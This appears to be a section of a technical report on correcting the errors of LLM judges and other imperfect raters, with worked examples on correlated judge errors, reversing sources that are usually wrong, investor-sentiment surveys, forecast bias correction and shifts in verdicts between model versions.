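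Dawid and Skene describe the procedure as slow but sure. In this example, A's estimated accuracy first falls to 86%, then gradually rises to the correct 90%, while B's falls to 80% and C's to 60%. The procedure then gives A's label more weight than B's and C's combined, which changes the labels of 120 outputs. The labels are now right 90% of the time, compared with 87.6% for the majority vote.

If the judges' errors are not independent, the procedure can give the most weight to less accurate judges. Suppose C always gives the same verdict as B. Independent judges who made errors would sometimes disagree, so the votes are best explained by B and C both being perfect. A agrees with them 74% of the time, so the procedure estimates that A is 74% accurate. It then adopts B's verdict on every output and is right only 80% of the time, although A is right 90% of the time.

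The procedure also needs the majority to be right more often than not. The votes in the table would be the same if the good and bad outputs swapped places and the three judges were right 10%, 20% and 40% of the time, so the votes alone can't rule this out. The procedure starts from the majority vote, which leads it to the explanation in which most judges are accurate. If most of them are usually wrong, it will label good outputs as bad and bad ones as good.

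### Errors in the reference labels

The Dawid-Skene procedure can include a human reviewer as another imperfect source with its own sensitivity and specificity. The corrections in earlier sections instead treat the reviewer's verdict as the truth, so if reviewers pass too many fluent but wrong answers, a PPI estimate will be too high by the same amount.

When the reviewer's mistakes are independent of the judge's, they make the judge look worse than it is. Suppose the reviewer and the judge are each right 90% of the time, and half the calibration items are good. They agree on 82% of items, so the judge's J appears to be 0.64 instead of 0.8. If the judge then grades a system with a true pass rate of 80%, its raw score will be 74%, and the Rogan-Gladen estimator will overcorrect this to 87.5%.

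Mistakes that the reviewer and the judge share make the judge look better than it is. If both reward confident fabrications, they will agree on those answers, and the calibration set won't reveal the problem. The Dawid-Skene procedure can't detect this either, because it uses agreement as evidence of accuracy. It may even give a careful reviewer a low reliability score if a large panel of judges shares a mistake that the reviewer avoids. A developer can look for shared mistakes with a check that doesn't have the same weakness, such as running the code or looking up the cited facts.

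Some reference labels come from language models. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, decided against using the benchmark RewardBench 2 because several of its categories have labels derived from models such as GPT-4o and Claude, which belong to the same families as the judges in the study.

### Finding a truth that the majority misses

Asking people to predict each other's answers can reveal when the majority is wrong. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (*A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, 2017) ask each person for an answer and a prediction of how others will answer. They then choose the *surprisingly popular* answer, the one that gets more votes than people predicted.

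A standard example is the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Many people say yes because it is a large and famous city, but the capital is Harrisburg. People who know this can also imagine that many others will get it wrong, as the podcast Data Skeptic explains.

Suppose 65% of people answer "yes", but on average people predict that 80% will. "No" then gets 35% of the votes instead of the predicted 20%, so the rule correctly chooses "no".

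The rule works under certain conditions. For example, suppose people know that 90% would say yes if Philadelphia were the capital and 65% would say yes if it weren't, but they aren't all sure whether it is. Their average prediction then falls between 65% and 90%. The actual yes vote is below that average if the true answer is no, and above it if the true answer is yes. In both cases, the true answer gets more votes than predicted.

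The rule can fail if people assume that others think as they do. Suppose everyone predicts that 90% of people will share their answer. The 65% who say "yes" predict that 10% will say "no", and the 35% who say "no" predict that 90% will. The average prediction for "no" is 38%, which is more than the 35% it receives, so the rule wrongly chooses "yes".

Prelec and colleagues tested the rule on questions about state capitals, general knowledge, and art prices, and on skin diagnoses by dermatologists. MIT reports that the rule made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote, 24.2% fewer than a vote weighted by confidence, and 22.2% fewer than choosing the answer with the highest average confidence.

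Unlike the Dawid-Skene procedure, the rule needs no record of the same people answering other questions. A developer could use it with specialist raters by also asking them for a prediction on each item. These tests used people, so they do not show whether language models can predict each other's mistakes well enough for the rule to work.

### How often language models share errors

Panels of language models contain far fewer independent opinions than they have members. Kohli tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 pairs of sentences, asking whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. The reference label was the majority answer of 100 people. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to only 2.2 independent judges, and five of them to about 2.

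All nine judges agreed on 319 pairs and were wrong on 9.1% of them. If their errors had been independent, they would have been wrong on about 0.02%. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation between their errors to 0.46.

The panel's majority verdict was right 72.0% of the time, almost the same as the best single judge at 71.8%. On two other sets of language questions, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points, although a developer would need reference labels to identify that judge. The Dawid-Skene procedure did not close those gaps. It was 1.3 points less accurate than the majority vote on the first set, about equal on the second and 0.8 points more accurate on the third.

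Ambiguous questions explain only part of the shared error. On 179 pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were still worth only 2.7 independent ones. Kohli estimates that panels of ten people would be worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent raters on the three sets, so people also share errors, but less than the models do.

A panel can still be better than any of its members. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of automatic labelling for online shopping, 21 combinations of models and prompts were equivalent to only 2.6 independent judges, but the panel outperformed each one. Errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, so adding a new family helped more than adding a new prompt.

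Choosing models from different companies does not always help this much. In Kohli's study, each of the three most correlated pairs combined models from different companies. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested newer judges on choosing the better of two answers. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each agreed with the reference label 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. Ten weaker judges, made from five small models with two prompts each, had an error correlation of 0.21 and were equivalent to 3.5 independent judges.

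Wrong reference labels could explain part of the correlation between the strong judges. If a label is wrong, every judge that answers correctly appears to make the same mistake. Suppose three judges err independently on 4% of items and 4% of the labels are wrong. Each judge will appear about 92% accurate, and their errors will appear to correlate at about 0.46. Hossain and colleagues took these items from RewardBench 2, the benchmark that Kohli avoided. They report that random label errors barely changed the correlation for the weaker judges, but those judges make so many errors of their own that a few wrong labels have much less effect.

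A higher effective number of judges does not guarantee a better verdict. Hossain and colleagues added five weak judges to six strong ones, which raised the effective number from 1.9 to 3.8 and the accuracy of the majority vote from 90.0% to 91.5%. But the three strong judges from different companies reached 93.3% without the weak ones.

The average correlation can also be low when a group of judges fail together. Hossain and colleagues simulated this by changing some reference labels so that judges with strong position bias appeared to make the same mistakes. The average correlation fell from 0.22 to 0.07, which made the panel look more independent. Yet among the items with the strongest agreement, only 79% of the majority verdicts were now correct. Selecting items by their support from judges outside the biased group raised this to 81%. On eight real datasets of factual claims, however,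 neither this rule nor one that discounted correlated votes did better than a plain majority.

Shared errors also affect comparisons between systems. Ten judges that each compare 100 pairs of answers give 1,000 votes, but the votes are not independent. In one test by Hossain and colleagues, treating the votes as independent produced a statistically significant difference in 79% of samples. Treating each pair of answers as one observation reduced this to 52%. A developer should therefore average the panel's votes on each item before calculating a confidence interval.

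### Letting a minority veto an output

A majority vote works badly when most judges are too lenient. In the Singapore study of feedback on student programs, most judges passed more than 75% of the invalid feedback. Jain and colleagues therefore tried a *minority veto*, in which an output fails if at least four of the 14 judges fail it.

They compared the methods by their largest error in estimating the share of valid feedback from any of the six labelled models:

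| Method | Largest error |
|---|---|
| Worst single judge | 17.6 points |
| Majority vote, original data | 14.8 points |
| Majority vote, repaired data | 4.8 points |
| Veto by four judges, repaired data | 2.8 points |

Much of the improvement came from repairing the data. Judges had often used the wrong format, which left 9.7% of verdicts missing. Matching misspelled or misplaced verdicts to the right feedback reduced this to 3.5%. Missing verdicts affected the veto much less than the majority vote, because a missing verdict does not count as a vote to fail.

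The veto caught 30.9% of the invalid feedback, compared with 19.2% for the majority vote, and passed 95.5% of the valid feedback. The veto would have been more effective with independent judges. If 14 of them each had a specificity of 25% and a sensitivity of 96%, a four-vote veto would catch about 48% of invalid feedback and wrongly fail about 0.2% of valid feedback. In reality, most of the invalid feedback got past at least 11 of the 14 judges.

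Jain and colleagues also used human labels to set the threshold at four votes, the number that worked best on the labelled feedback, so a developer with no labels would not know how many votes to require.

The veto estimated the share of valid feedback well partly because its mistakes cancelled out. About 7.5% of the feedback was invalid. The veto wrongly passed about two thirds of that, or 5% of all feedback, and wrongly failed about 4% of all feedback. If 30% of the feedback had been invalid, the same error rates would have given a pass rate of 88%, when only 70% was valid. A developer can correct the pass rate with the Rogan-Gladen estimator by treating the panel as a single judge, but the veto's J is only 0.26, so the corrected rate would need many labels to be precise.

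## Reversing a source that is usually wrong

A judge that is usually wrong can be as informative as one that is usually right. Suppose a judge passes 40% of good outputs and 65% of bad ones. Its sensitivity is 0.40 and its specificity is 0.35, so its J is −0.25. Swapping its passes and fails gives a sensitivity of 0.60, a specificity of 0.65 and a J of +0.25.

A developer who only needs a corrected average doesn't have to reverse the judge's verdicts, because the Rogan-Gladen estimator also works with a negative J. If 60% of a system's outputs are good, this judge passes 50% of all outputs, and the formula gives (0.50 + 0.35 − 1) / (−0.25) = 0.60. PPI++ also works, with a negative weight λ. Ordinary PPI fixes the weight at 1, so with this judge it would be less precise than the human labels alone.

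Reversal matters when a developer uses verdicts one at a time, for example to remove bad outputs or choose the better of two answers. It also matters in training, where *Rate or Fate?* (2026) finds that a reward with a negative J makes wrong answers more common until they dominate.

The gain from a correct reversal may still be small. If half the outputs are good, the reversed verdicts in this example have a correlation of about 0.25 with the truth. Using PPI++ to combine them with 200 human labels gives an estimate about as precise as one from 213 human labels alone.

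A judge can be wrong more often than right and still have a positive J. Suppose 90% of a system's outputs are good, and a judge passes 40% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones. It is right only 45% of the time, but its J is +0.30. Reversing its verdicts would raise its accuracy to 55% but change its J to −0.30, so it would tend to favour the worse of two systems.

### When reversal works

Reversal works best when the question has only two possible answers, because a source that is always wrong then reveals the right one every time. With four options, such a source rules out only one, which raises the chance of a correct guess from 25% to 33%. If the source is right 10% of the time, guessing among the other three options gives a 30% chance.

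*Ability of AI detection tools and humans to accurately identify different forms of AI-generated written content* illustrates the problem with a third answer. Raters could classify a text as human, AI-generated or a mixture:

| | Rated human | Rated AI | Rated a mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 texts by people | 5 | 13 | 12 |
| 30 texts by AI alone | 10 | 3 | 17 |

When raters chose "human" or "AI", they were right on 8 of 31 texts, so the opposite answers would have been right on 23. But raters answered "mixture" for the other 29 of the 60 texts, and that answer has no opposite. J is +0.23 if all 29 count as correct and −0.73 if they all count as wrong.

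The developer also needs enough labels to show that J is below zero. For a source that is right about half the time, a 95% confidence interval for J extends roughly

1.96 × √(0.5/m)

on either side of the estimate, where m is the number of good outputs in the calibration set and also the number of bad ones. An estimate of −0.05 therefore excludes zero only with about 770 labels of each kind. Even if the true J is −0.05, a calibration set of that size has only about a 50% chance of producing an estimate that low. The table shows how many labels it takes to raise that chance to 80%:

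| J | Labels of each kind for an estimate at this J to exclude zero | Labels of each kind for an 80% chance of excluding zero |
|---|---|---|
| −0.05 | 770 | 1,570 |
| −0.10 | 190 | 390 |
| −0.25 | 30 | 60 |

A source with a J close to zero is therefore rarely worth reversing, because the developer would need more than 3,000 labels to be fairly sure of getting a judge with a J of just 0.05.

These figures apply to a source that the developer chose before seeing its results. If the developer instead picks the worst of many sources on a small sample, its measured J may be negative only by chance. Suppose a developer tests 20 judges that all decide by coin toss, each on 50 good and 50 bad outputs. On average, the worst one will have a measured J of about −0.19, and the chance that at least one judge's interval lies entirely below zero is about 40%. Reversing that judge's decisions would leave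 them as random as before. The developer can avoid this mistake by choosing a source on one set of labels and measuring its J on a new set.

### Judges and raters that score below chance

Most language models judge much better than chance. In *Judge's Verdict* (2025), 36 of 54 judges gave scores that correlated with human scores at 0.80 or higher.

*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found a possible exception on LLMBar, a benchmark of paired answers in which the worse answer often looks better on the surface. The small model Qwen3-1.7B chose the better answer 46.3% of the time. Reversing its choices would have raised that to 53.7%, but distinguishing that accuracy from chance takes about 700 comparisons.

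Repeated judgements gave little support for reversing this model's choices. The majority of three votes was right 47.5% of the time, and the majority of five 48.2%. If the votes had been independent, each with a 46.3% chance of being right, accuracy would have fallen to about 44% and 43%. Swapping the order of the answers also changed the model's choice in 32% of cases, so many of its choices depended on position.

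A misleading test set can also make a judge's J negative when it would be positive on ordinary outputs. A judge that prefers polished answers will do badly on pairs in which the polished answer is wrong. Reversing its verdicts would favor unpolished answers, which is a mistake wherever polished answers are usually better.

People trying to recognise AI-generated material have produced clearer cases of negative J. In *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs*, Kramer, Jones and colleagues (2025) first showed each of 110 participants 96 images of unfamiliar faces, half of them real photographs and half generated by ChatGPT. The researchers had asked ChatGPT to imitate the lighting and background of real photographs, then adjusted the generated images' brightness, contrast and blur to match.

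Participants recognised about 62% of the real photographs but only 20% of the generated faces, which gives a J of −0.18. Reversing their answers would have raised accuracy from 43% to 57%. They often found the same real photographs easy or difficult as different participants had in an earlier study, so they were not guessing at random. But their J could change with a different image generator or without the researchers' adjustments.

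*Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) found that both the model and its instructions affected whether raters were usually wrong. In each of 1,023 games, a participant exchanged messages with a person and an AI system for up to five minutes, then chose which one was the person. Some models had instructions to adopt the persona of an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang.

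| AI system | Raters right | Right after reversal |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, with persona | 27% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, with persona | 44% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, no persona | 62% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, no persona | 64% | 36% |
| ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s | 77% | 23% |
| GPT-4o, no persona | 79% | 21% |

Reversing the raters' judgments would have greatly improved accuracy against GPT-4.5 with the persona and greatly reduced it against GPT-4o. Across all the games, it would have reduced accuracy from 53% to 47%. Accuracy also varied between groups of raters. Against Llama with the persona, participants from a paid online pool were right 35% of the time, while undergraduates were right 55% of the time, which is not clearly different from chance.

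The gains from reversal in these examples are calculated from the same answers that revealed the negative J. They show how much reversal could have achieved, but they are not out-of-sample tests.

### Investor surveys as a contrary signal

For decades, investors have tried to profit from other people's mistakes. A contrarian buys when most others are *bearish* (expect share prices to fall) and sells when most are *bullish* (expect them to rise).

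Solt and Statman (1988), in *How Useful is the Sentiment Index?*, tested a popular version of this rule. Since 1963, Investors Intelligence had surveyed investment newsletters and published bears as a share of all bulls and bears. Its editor, Abe Cohen, began collecting the figures hoping that the newsletters were right. After a couple of years, he decided that the index "worked the other way". He based that conclusion on a short record, so it needed testing on later data.

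Solt and Statman compared the index with changes in the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of large American companies, from January 1963 to September 1985. They used 294 non-overlapping periods of four weeks, 46 of 26 weeks and 23 of 52 weeks. If newsletters were usually wrong, a high share of bears should have preceded rising prices. The slopes for the three period lengths were −0.004, −0.038 and 0.087, and none differed significantly from zero.

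Extreme readings were no better. When bears exceeded 55%, prices rose 37 times and fell 37 times over the next four weeks, although a textbook had said they generally rose. Solt and Statman also tried a rule that predicted a rise when the index was above 0.52 and a fall when it was below 0.29. It was right in 99 of 208 cases, or 48%, over four weeks. Following the newsletters instead of opposing them would have been right 52% of the time, also indistinguishable from chance.

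The index had looked useful because newsletter writers became more bearish after prices fell. It therefore averaged 0.52 at the market's lowest point each year and 0.29 at its highest. An investor can identify a market low only later, but on a chart, a peak in pessimism near the low looks like a successful contrary signal, and the times when pessimism rose and prices kept falling are easy to overlook. A developer can make the same mistake by remembering a judge's most striking errors without counting how often it was right.

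Clarke and Statman (1998) also found in *Bullish or Bearish?* that newsletter writers' sentiment did not forecast returns, but that past returns affected their sentiment. But the contrarian reading remained popular. In 2000, the Los Angeles Times article *Market Optimism Falls, But It's Usually Worse at Bottoms* reported that 50.5% of newsletters were still bullish and presented this as a sign that prices had further to fall.

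Other groups of investors seemed more promising. Fisher and Statman (2000), in *Investor Sentiment and Stock Returns*, studied Wall Street strategists, individual investors and newsletter writers, using data from 1987 to 1998. Greater optimism in each group preceded lower returns, but the link was statistically significant only for strategists and individual investors. The strategists' sentiment was unrelated to that of the other two groups, so the two significant results were not measurements of the same mood.

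Hengelbrock, Theissen and Westheide (2009), in *Market Response to Investor Sentiment*, tested whether such links lasted. For the United States, they used a weekly survey by the American Association of Individual Investors (AAII), whose members say whether they expect the market to rise, fall or stay the same over the next six months. For Germany, they used Sentix, a similar weekly survey of about 800 investors, roughly three quarters of them individuals and the rest institutions.

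The researchers measured net optimism, which is the share of bulls minus the share of bears. They then used regression to predict returns over the next 1, 4, 8, 13 and 26 weeks, allowing for interest rates, exchange rates and recent returns. The table shows how returns changed with each ten-point rise in net optimism:

| Survey and period | Next 4 weeks | Next 26 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 1987–1994 | −0.4% | −1.4% |
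| United States, 1994–2001 | −0.4% | −0.9% |
| United States, 2001–2008 | +0.3% | −0.1% |
| Germany, 2001–2008 | +1.1% | −0.2% |

Both effects were statistically significant in the first American period, but only the four-week effect was significant in the second. In the third, the four-week effect was positive, but the evidence for it was weak. Hengelbrock and colleagues conclude that the American signal largely disappeared after 1994.

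The German link was also positive over one to eight weeks, so a contrarian there would have tended to lose money. Over the same years, American and German results were similar at short horizons, although the two countries look like opposites if one compares the whole American record with the German one. This suggests that the period mattered more than the country.

LeCompte's *AAII Investor Sentiment as a Stock Market Indicator* extends the American comparison to July 2025. The correlation between net optimism and returns over the next 26 weeks was −0.11 for the whole period from July 1987, −0.22 in the first half and −0.01 in the second. Even in the first half, optimism accounted for only about 5% of the variation in returns. If both quantities followed bell curves, above-average optimism would have preceded below-average returns about 57% of the time in the first half and almost exactly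 50% in the second.

### Why the American signal may have faded

A signal can fade because people use it. Suppose optimism pushes the price of a $100 share up to $105, and the price usually returns to $100 over the next six months. A contrarian who bets against the share gains $5 when it does. If enough traders make this bet as soon as a survey reveals the optimism, the price falls to $100 that day. The optimists were just as wrong as before, but their optimism no longer predicts a later fall because the price has already fallen.

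Hengelbrock and colleagues looked for this reaction on the days the surveys came out. From 1987 to 1994, American share prices tended to fall when AAII published high optimism. Ten extra points of net optimism went with a fall of about 0.05% that day, but 1.4% over the next 26 weeks. In Germany, prices rose on publication days when optimism was high, and tended to keep rising for several weeks. Traders in both countries therefore seem to have used part of the information. They may have left the rest because a mispriced share can become more mispriced before its price corrects.

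However, the American evidence does not fit the simple explanation that traders gradually learned to use the survey, because the effect on publication days disappeared along with the longer-term effect. If traders had reacted more strongly to each publication, the publication-day effect should have grown. They might have started acting before publication, perhaps by predicting optimism from recent price rises, but that would not show up on publication days.

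Changes in the survey are another possible explanation. In 2000, AAII began collecting answers online instead of by post, which removed a delay of several days and may have changed which members replied. The membership may also have changed. The switch came near the end of the 1994–2001 period, so it can't explain why the 26-week link was already weaker in those years.

Hengelbrock and colleagues also suggest that the surveys captured different stages of mispricing. American optimism may have been highest when shares were already too expensive and about to fall. German optimism may have come earlier, before shares became too expensive, so it predicted a rise first. This fits the German results, in which the effect grew over the first eight weeks and had disappeared by 26 weeks.

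The original American link may also have been partly luck. Researchers can test many surveys, periods and horizons, and the strongest results are likely to shrink on new data even if nobody trades on them. The evidence does not show how much each explanation contributed.

Using a judge's verdict on a finished answer does not change the answer, so a judge's signal does not fade in this way unless a system trains on it.

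### Betting against individual forecasters

In *Finfluencers* (2024), Kakhbod, Kazempour and colleagues looked for individual advisers whose recommendations were worth reversing. They studied 72 million posts by more than 29,000 people on StockTwits, a social network for investors. For each person, they calculated the average return over the 20 trading days after each post, minus the return that broad market factors would predict. They counted a fall in price as a gain if the post had been negative.

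Individual results were very noisy. The median return was about −0.4% a month, while the median standard error was 2.9 percentage points. Choosing the people with the worst records would therefore have selected many who were just unlucky. Kakhbod and colleagues instead fitted a model in which each person had positive, zero or negative skill and luck added random error to their results.

The model classified 28% of people as skilled, 17% as unskilled and 55% as "antiskilled". Following the antiskilled group's advice produced returns 2.3% a month below the benchmark. This group tended to recommend shares that had already risen, which plausibly explains their mistakes. A known cause makes a negative J more credible, and an analyst can check whether that cause still applies when conditions change.

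*Finfluencers* reports that skill and antiskill persisted, but its test compares estimates from the first year with estimates from the whole period, which includes that year, so some agreement was inevitable. The April 2023 version reports more direct evidence for reversal, a contrarian strategy that earned 1.2% a month out of sample. The December 2024 abstract no longer includes that result.

Two investment funds tested a single forecaster, the American television commentator Jim Cramer. Tuttle Capital Management launched both in March 2023. One bought shares that Cramer recommended, and the other bet against them. Roth (2023), in *Allan Roth: Lessons From 2 Jim Cramer ETFs*, compared their returns up to 28 August with those of a fund covering the whole American market:

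| Fund | Return |
|---|---|
| Following Cramer | +2.1% |
| Opposing Cramer | −3.5% |
| Whole market | +10.7% |

The opposing fund used *short positions*, which involve borrowing shares, selling them and buying them back later. A short position makes money if the price falls and loses money if it rises. Suppose the market gains 10% and a recommended share gains only 4%. The recommendation was poor compared with the market, but shorting the share still loses 4%. An investor who bought the market and shorted an equal amount of that share would gain 6%.

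The rising market obscured some evidence in favour of reversal. The fund that followed Cramer trailed the market by 8.6 percentage points, so buying the market and shorting that fund would have gained roughly that much before costs. The opposing fund lost money partly because it also bet against the whole market.

A high share of good outputs creates a similar problem for a reversed judge. Suppose 90% of outputs are good, and a judge passes 90% of the good ones and all of the bad ones. Its J is −0.10, but it is right 81% of the time. Reversing its verdicts raises J to +0.10 but lowers accuracy to 19%. The reversed verdicts still contain information about quality, but a developer who used them directly would reject 90% of the good outputs.

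The funds' results are weak evidence of whether Cramer's advice was reliably wrong. Roth points out that it takes decades to prove skill in choosing shares. Each fund also held fewer than 30 investments, and a few companies usually produce most of the market's gains. A small random selection is therefore likely to miss those companies and trail the market. Fees of about 1% a year reduced both funds' returns further.

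The fund following Cramer closed after about six months. InvestmentNews' *Second ETF inspired by Jim Cramer closing* (2024) reported that the fund betting against him had lost 15% since its launch and would stop trading on 13 February 2024. *Inverse Jim Cramer ETF Shuttered* (2024) compares that loss with gains of 25% for the S&P 500 and 19% for a fund that combined ordinary and short positions.

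The opposing fund also did not reverse Cramer's advice exactly. By August 2023, about 20% of its positions were bets that prices would rise, because the manager had started buying shares that Cramer said to sell. Cramer made so many recommendations that the manager had to choose which ones to oppose and when to end each bet. The fund's losses therefore reflected those choices as well as the quality of Cramer's advice.

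## Whether a measured bias lasts over time

A correction fitted to past verdicts helps with the next one only if the source keeps making similar errors. The past verdicts alone can't show whether it will. Subtracting a source's average error from a set of verdicts never increases the squared error on that set, even if the average differed from zero only by chance. Almost any correction therefore looks useful when tested on the data used to fit it.

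An out-of-sample test uses only what an analyst would have known at the time:

1. Estimate the bias from all the errors known by a given date.
2. Use the estimate to correct the next verdict.
3. When the correct answer arrives, record the squared errors of the raw and corrected verdicts.
4. Add the new error to the history, move forward one step and repeat.
5. Compare the two totals at the end.

Economic forecasts suit this test because some surveys have asked the same questions for decades.

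### How a correction can increase the error

Suppose a developer measures a judge's bias once a week for 40 weeks and finds that it scores essays two points too high. An update then makes the judge score one point too low. If the developer keeps subtracting two points, the corrected scores are three points too low, which is three times the error in the raw scores.

How long the damage lasts depends on how much history the developer uses. If every week counts equally, the estimated bias k weeks after the update is (80 − k)/(40 + k). The table compares this method with two others, giving the size of the error in points:

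| Weeks of data since the update | No correction | Subtract average of all weeks | Subtract average of last 8 weeks | Subtract half the average of all weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 1 | 2.7 | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| 8 | 1 | 2.5 | 0 | 1.8 |
| 20 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1.5 |
| 80 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

For 80 weeks, a correction based on the full history is worse than no correction. An eight-week window recovers much faster, but real errors also contain noise, which this example leaves out, and a short window averages out less of it.

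If individual errors are independent and have a standard deviation of s, the average of m errors has a variance of s²/m. Subtracting that average from later scores removes the squared bias from the mean squared error but adds s²/m, so the correction helps only if the bias is larger than s/√m. For example, if the bias is one point and s is four points, correcting with a window of eight errors raises the mean squared error from 17 to 18, while a window of 40 lowers it to 16.4.

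Shrinking the correction towards zero can make a short window useful. Subtracting half of the average of the eight errors leaves a quarter of the squared bias and adds a quarter of the variance that subtracting the full average would add, which lowers the mean squared error to 16.75. But if the bias is large and stable, shrinking leaves part of it uncorrected for no benefit.

### Most published corrections fail out of sample

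Eva and Winkler (2023), in *A Comprehensive Empirical Evaluation of Biases in Expectation Formation*, tested the biases that economists had reported by 2022. They used the Survey of Professional Forecasters (SPF), the Blue Chip survey of interest-rate forecasts, and two surveys of American households. They made the first correction after 40 periods, which is ten years of quarterly data, and added each new outcome to the history. Their measure is

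(squared error of raw forecasts − squared error of corrected forecasts) / squared error of raw forecasts

A value of +10% means that the correction removed a tenth of the squared error, and a negative value means that it added error.

The table shows two of the corrections, applied to average forecasts three quarters ahead. One removes the average past error. The other moves each forecast further in the direction of its latest revision, because Coibion and Gorodnichenko (2015) found that forecasters revise too little.

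| Forecast | Removing the average error | Extending the latest revision |
|---|---|---|
| Inflation (GDP deflator) | −42% | −2% |
| GDP growth | −4% | −12% |
| Unemployment | −3% | −25% |
| Federal funds rate | +6% | +20% |
| Yield on Baa corporate bonds | +40% | +5% |

Removing the average error made forecasts worse for 11 of the 12 economic variables other than interest rates, and extending revisions made them worse for nine. During the pandemic in 2020, for example, forecasters cut their forecasts of economic growth, and extending those revisions cut the forecasts further. The economy then recovered faster than even the original forecasts implied.

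A bias can also look permanent because it was large for a short time. Tabor's *Do Professional Forecasters Make the Same Systematic Forecast Errors Over Time?* describes work with Roman Frydman on inflation forecasts from the Survey of Professional Forecasters from 1970 to 2021. Over the whole period, inflation tended to exceed the forecast when forecasters had revised it upward. When Frydman and Tabor let this relationship change over time, it was significantly positive only from mid-1972 to early 1974.

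The bias in household forecasts changed more slowly. In the Michigan survey, the average inflation forecast was too high for about two decades from 1990, but after 2020 inflation rose much faster than households expected. Removing the average error would have reduced the squared error by 24% with hindsight, but by only 3% in real time.

Eva and Winkler also tried a moving window of 40 quarters, which should adapt faster when a bias changes. It generally did not help, because estimates from less data were noisier.

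### Two biases that lasted

Removing the average error from interest-rate forecasts reduced the squared error by 6% to 40% for all eight rates that Eva and Winkler tested. Interest rates fell for decades, and forecasters repeatedly underestimated the decline. The correction depended on that decline, so it would overshoot if rates began to rise unexpectedly. It failed for all three gaps between rates, such as that between ten-year and two-year government bonds.

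The other lasting bias was that forecasters differed too much from one another. Someone whose last forecast was above the average tended to forecast too high again. Moving each person's forecast towards the average, based on how far their last one had been from it, reduced the error for all 23 variables, by 1% to 21%. For household inflation forecasts, a similar correction removed at least 80% of the squared error, because households' answers varied enormously.

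A developer could apply the same idea to raters by moving an unusually harsh or lenient rater's scores partway towards the pool's average.

### Correcting only when the bias is clear

In *Improving Biased Forecasts in Real Time*, Croushore (2026) tried more cautious corrections on SPF forecasts of inflation over the next year. These forecasts had almost no bias on average, because periods of overprediction and underprediction cancelled out. A correction could therefore help only if each period lasted long enough for an analyst to detect it and adjust the forecasts.

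Governments also revise economic statistics, so a forecast's error depends on which version of the outcome an analyst uses. Croushore compared three approaches:

- **Continuously updated:** use the latest figures available at each date.
- **Benchmark-consistent:** use the last figures published before each major change in definitions or methods.
- **Vintage-specific:** use only figures at the same stage of revision, in this case the first release.

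When developers rewrite their labelling guidelines, an error under the old guidelines may not be an error under the new ones, so old reference labels can give a misleading estimate of the current bias.

Croushore estimated the bias over moving windows of five or ten years. Some corrections applied every quarter, and others only when a statistical test found that the bias had been unstable or different from zero. The test allowed for the large number of windows examined. Croushore also tried halving each correction. The table shows the change in typical error from 1980 to 2018, with the range across the three approaches:

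| Correction | Five-year window | Ten-year window |
|---|---|---|
| Full, every quarter | +6% to +13% | +17% to +25% |
| Full, only when the test finds bias | +3% to +8% | −5% to −1% |
| Half, every quarter | −4% to −1% | +3% to +7% |
| Half, only when the test finds bias | −3% to 0% | −6% to −2% |

Correcting in full every quarter always increased the error, and the longer window increased it more, as one would expect if the bias often changed direction. Halving the correction or waiting for the test usually helped. Three of the 24 combinations reduced the error by at least 5%, all with a ten-year window and the test. But none of the improvements was statistically significant, and the best of 24 results would probably look worse on new data. The comparison also leaves out the pandemic.

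### Why a machine-learning correction did better

*Belief Distortions and Macroeconomic Fluctuations* (Bianchi, Ludvigson and Ma, 2022) improved on survey forecasts more consistently. From 1995 to 2018, its algorithm reduced the squared error of the median forecast in the Survey of Professional Forecasters by 15% for inflation and 12% for GDP growth. It reduced the squared error of the median household's inflation forecast by 38%.

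Unlike the simpler corrections, Bianchi and colleagues' method combines the survey forecast with about 70 other predictors, many of which summarise large sets of economic and financial data. It can therefore lower the forecast in one quarter and raise it in the next, even if the average past error has not changed. When they tried the simple correction based on revisions, it was no longer useful out of sample, which agrees with Eva and Winkler's results.

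The algorithm also protected against unstable biases. Each quarter, it tried different window lengths and amounts of shrinkage on past data and used the combination with the smallest error. It departed from the survey forecast only if doing so would have reduced the error on those past data.

The gap between these results and Croushore's is smaller than it looks. A 15% reduction in squared error is about an 8% reduction in typical error, compared with Croushore's best result of 6%. Bianchi and colleagues' evaluation also ended before the pandemic, and during the 2007 to 2009 recession their algorithm made errors about as large as the forecasters'.

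They also designed the algorithm after the period they tested it on, although it used only past data at each step. *Bias Tracker*, a website that publishes updated forecasts from a neural-network version of the method, could allow a test on later data.

A developer could similarly predict a judge's errors from the task, topic and length of each output, but would need a long record of reference labels. Bianchi and colleagues had about 25 years of SPF forecasts to draw on before their first test.

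### How verdicts change when the judge changes

A judge's bias can change overnight if its provider replaces the model or a developer edits the prompt. Guo (2026), in *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, had 20 models review papers submitted to ICLR 2027, a machine-learning conference. Five versions of Claude Opus came out between February and September 2026, and they gave very different verdicts on the same 24 papers, minus a few exclusions:

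| Reviewer | Share of ratings in favour of acceptance |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 82% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 46% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 54% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 17% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 12% |
| Human reviewers | 31% |

Relative to the human reviewers, the bias went from 51 points too lenient to 19 points too strict. Subtracting the earlier 51-point bias from Opus 5.5's result would give an acceptance rate of −39%. The sample is small, but the acceptance rate also fell by 52 points between Opus 4.6 and 5.5 on 183 randomly chosen papers, and by 53 points between two Gemini models on 60 papers.

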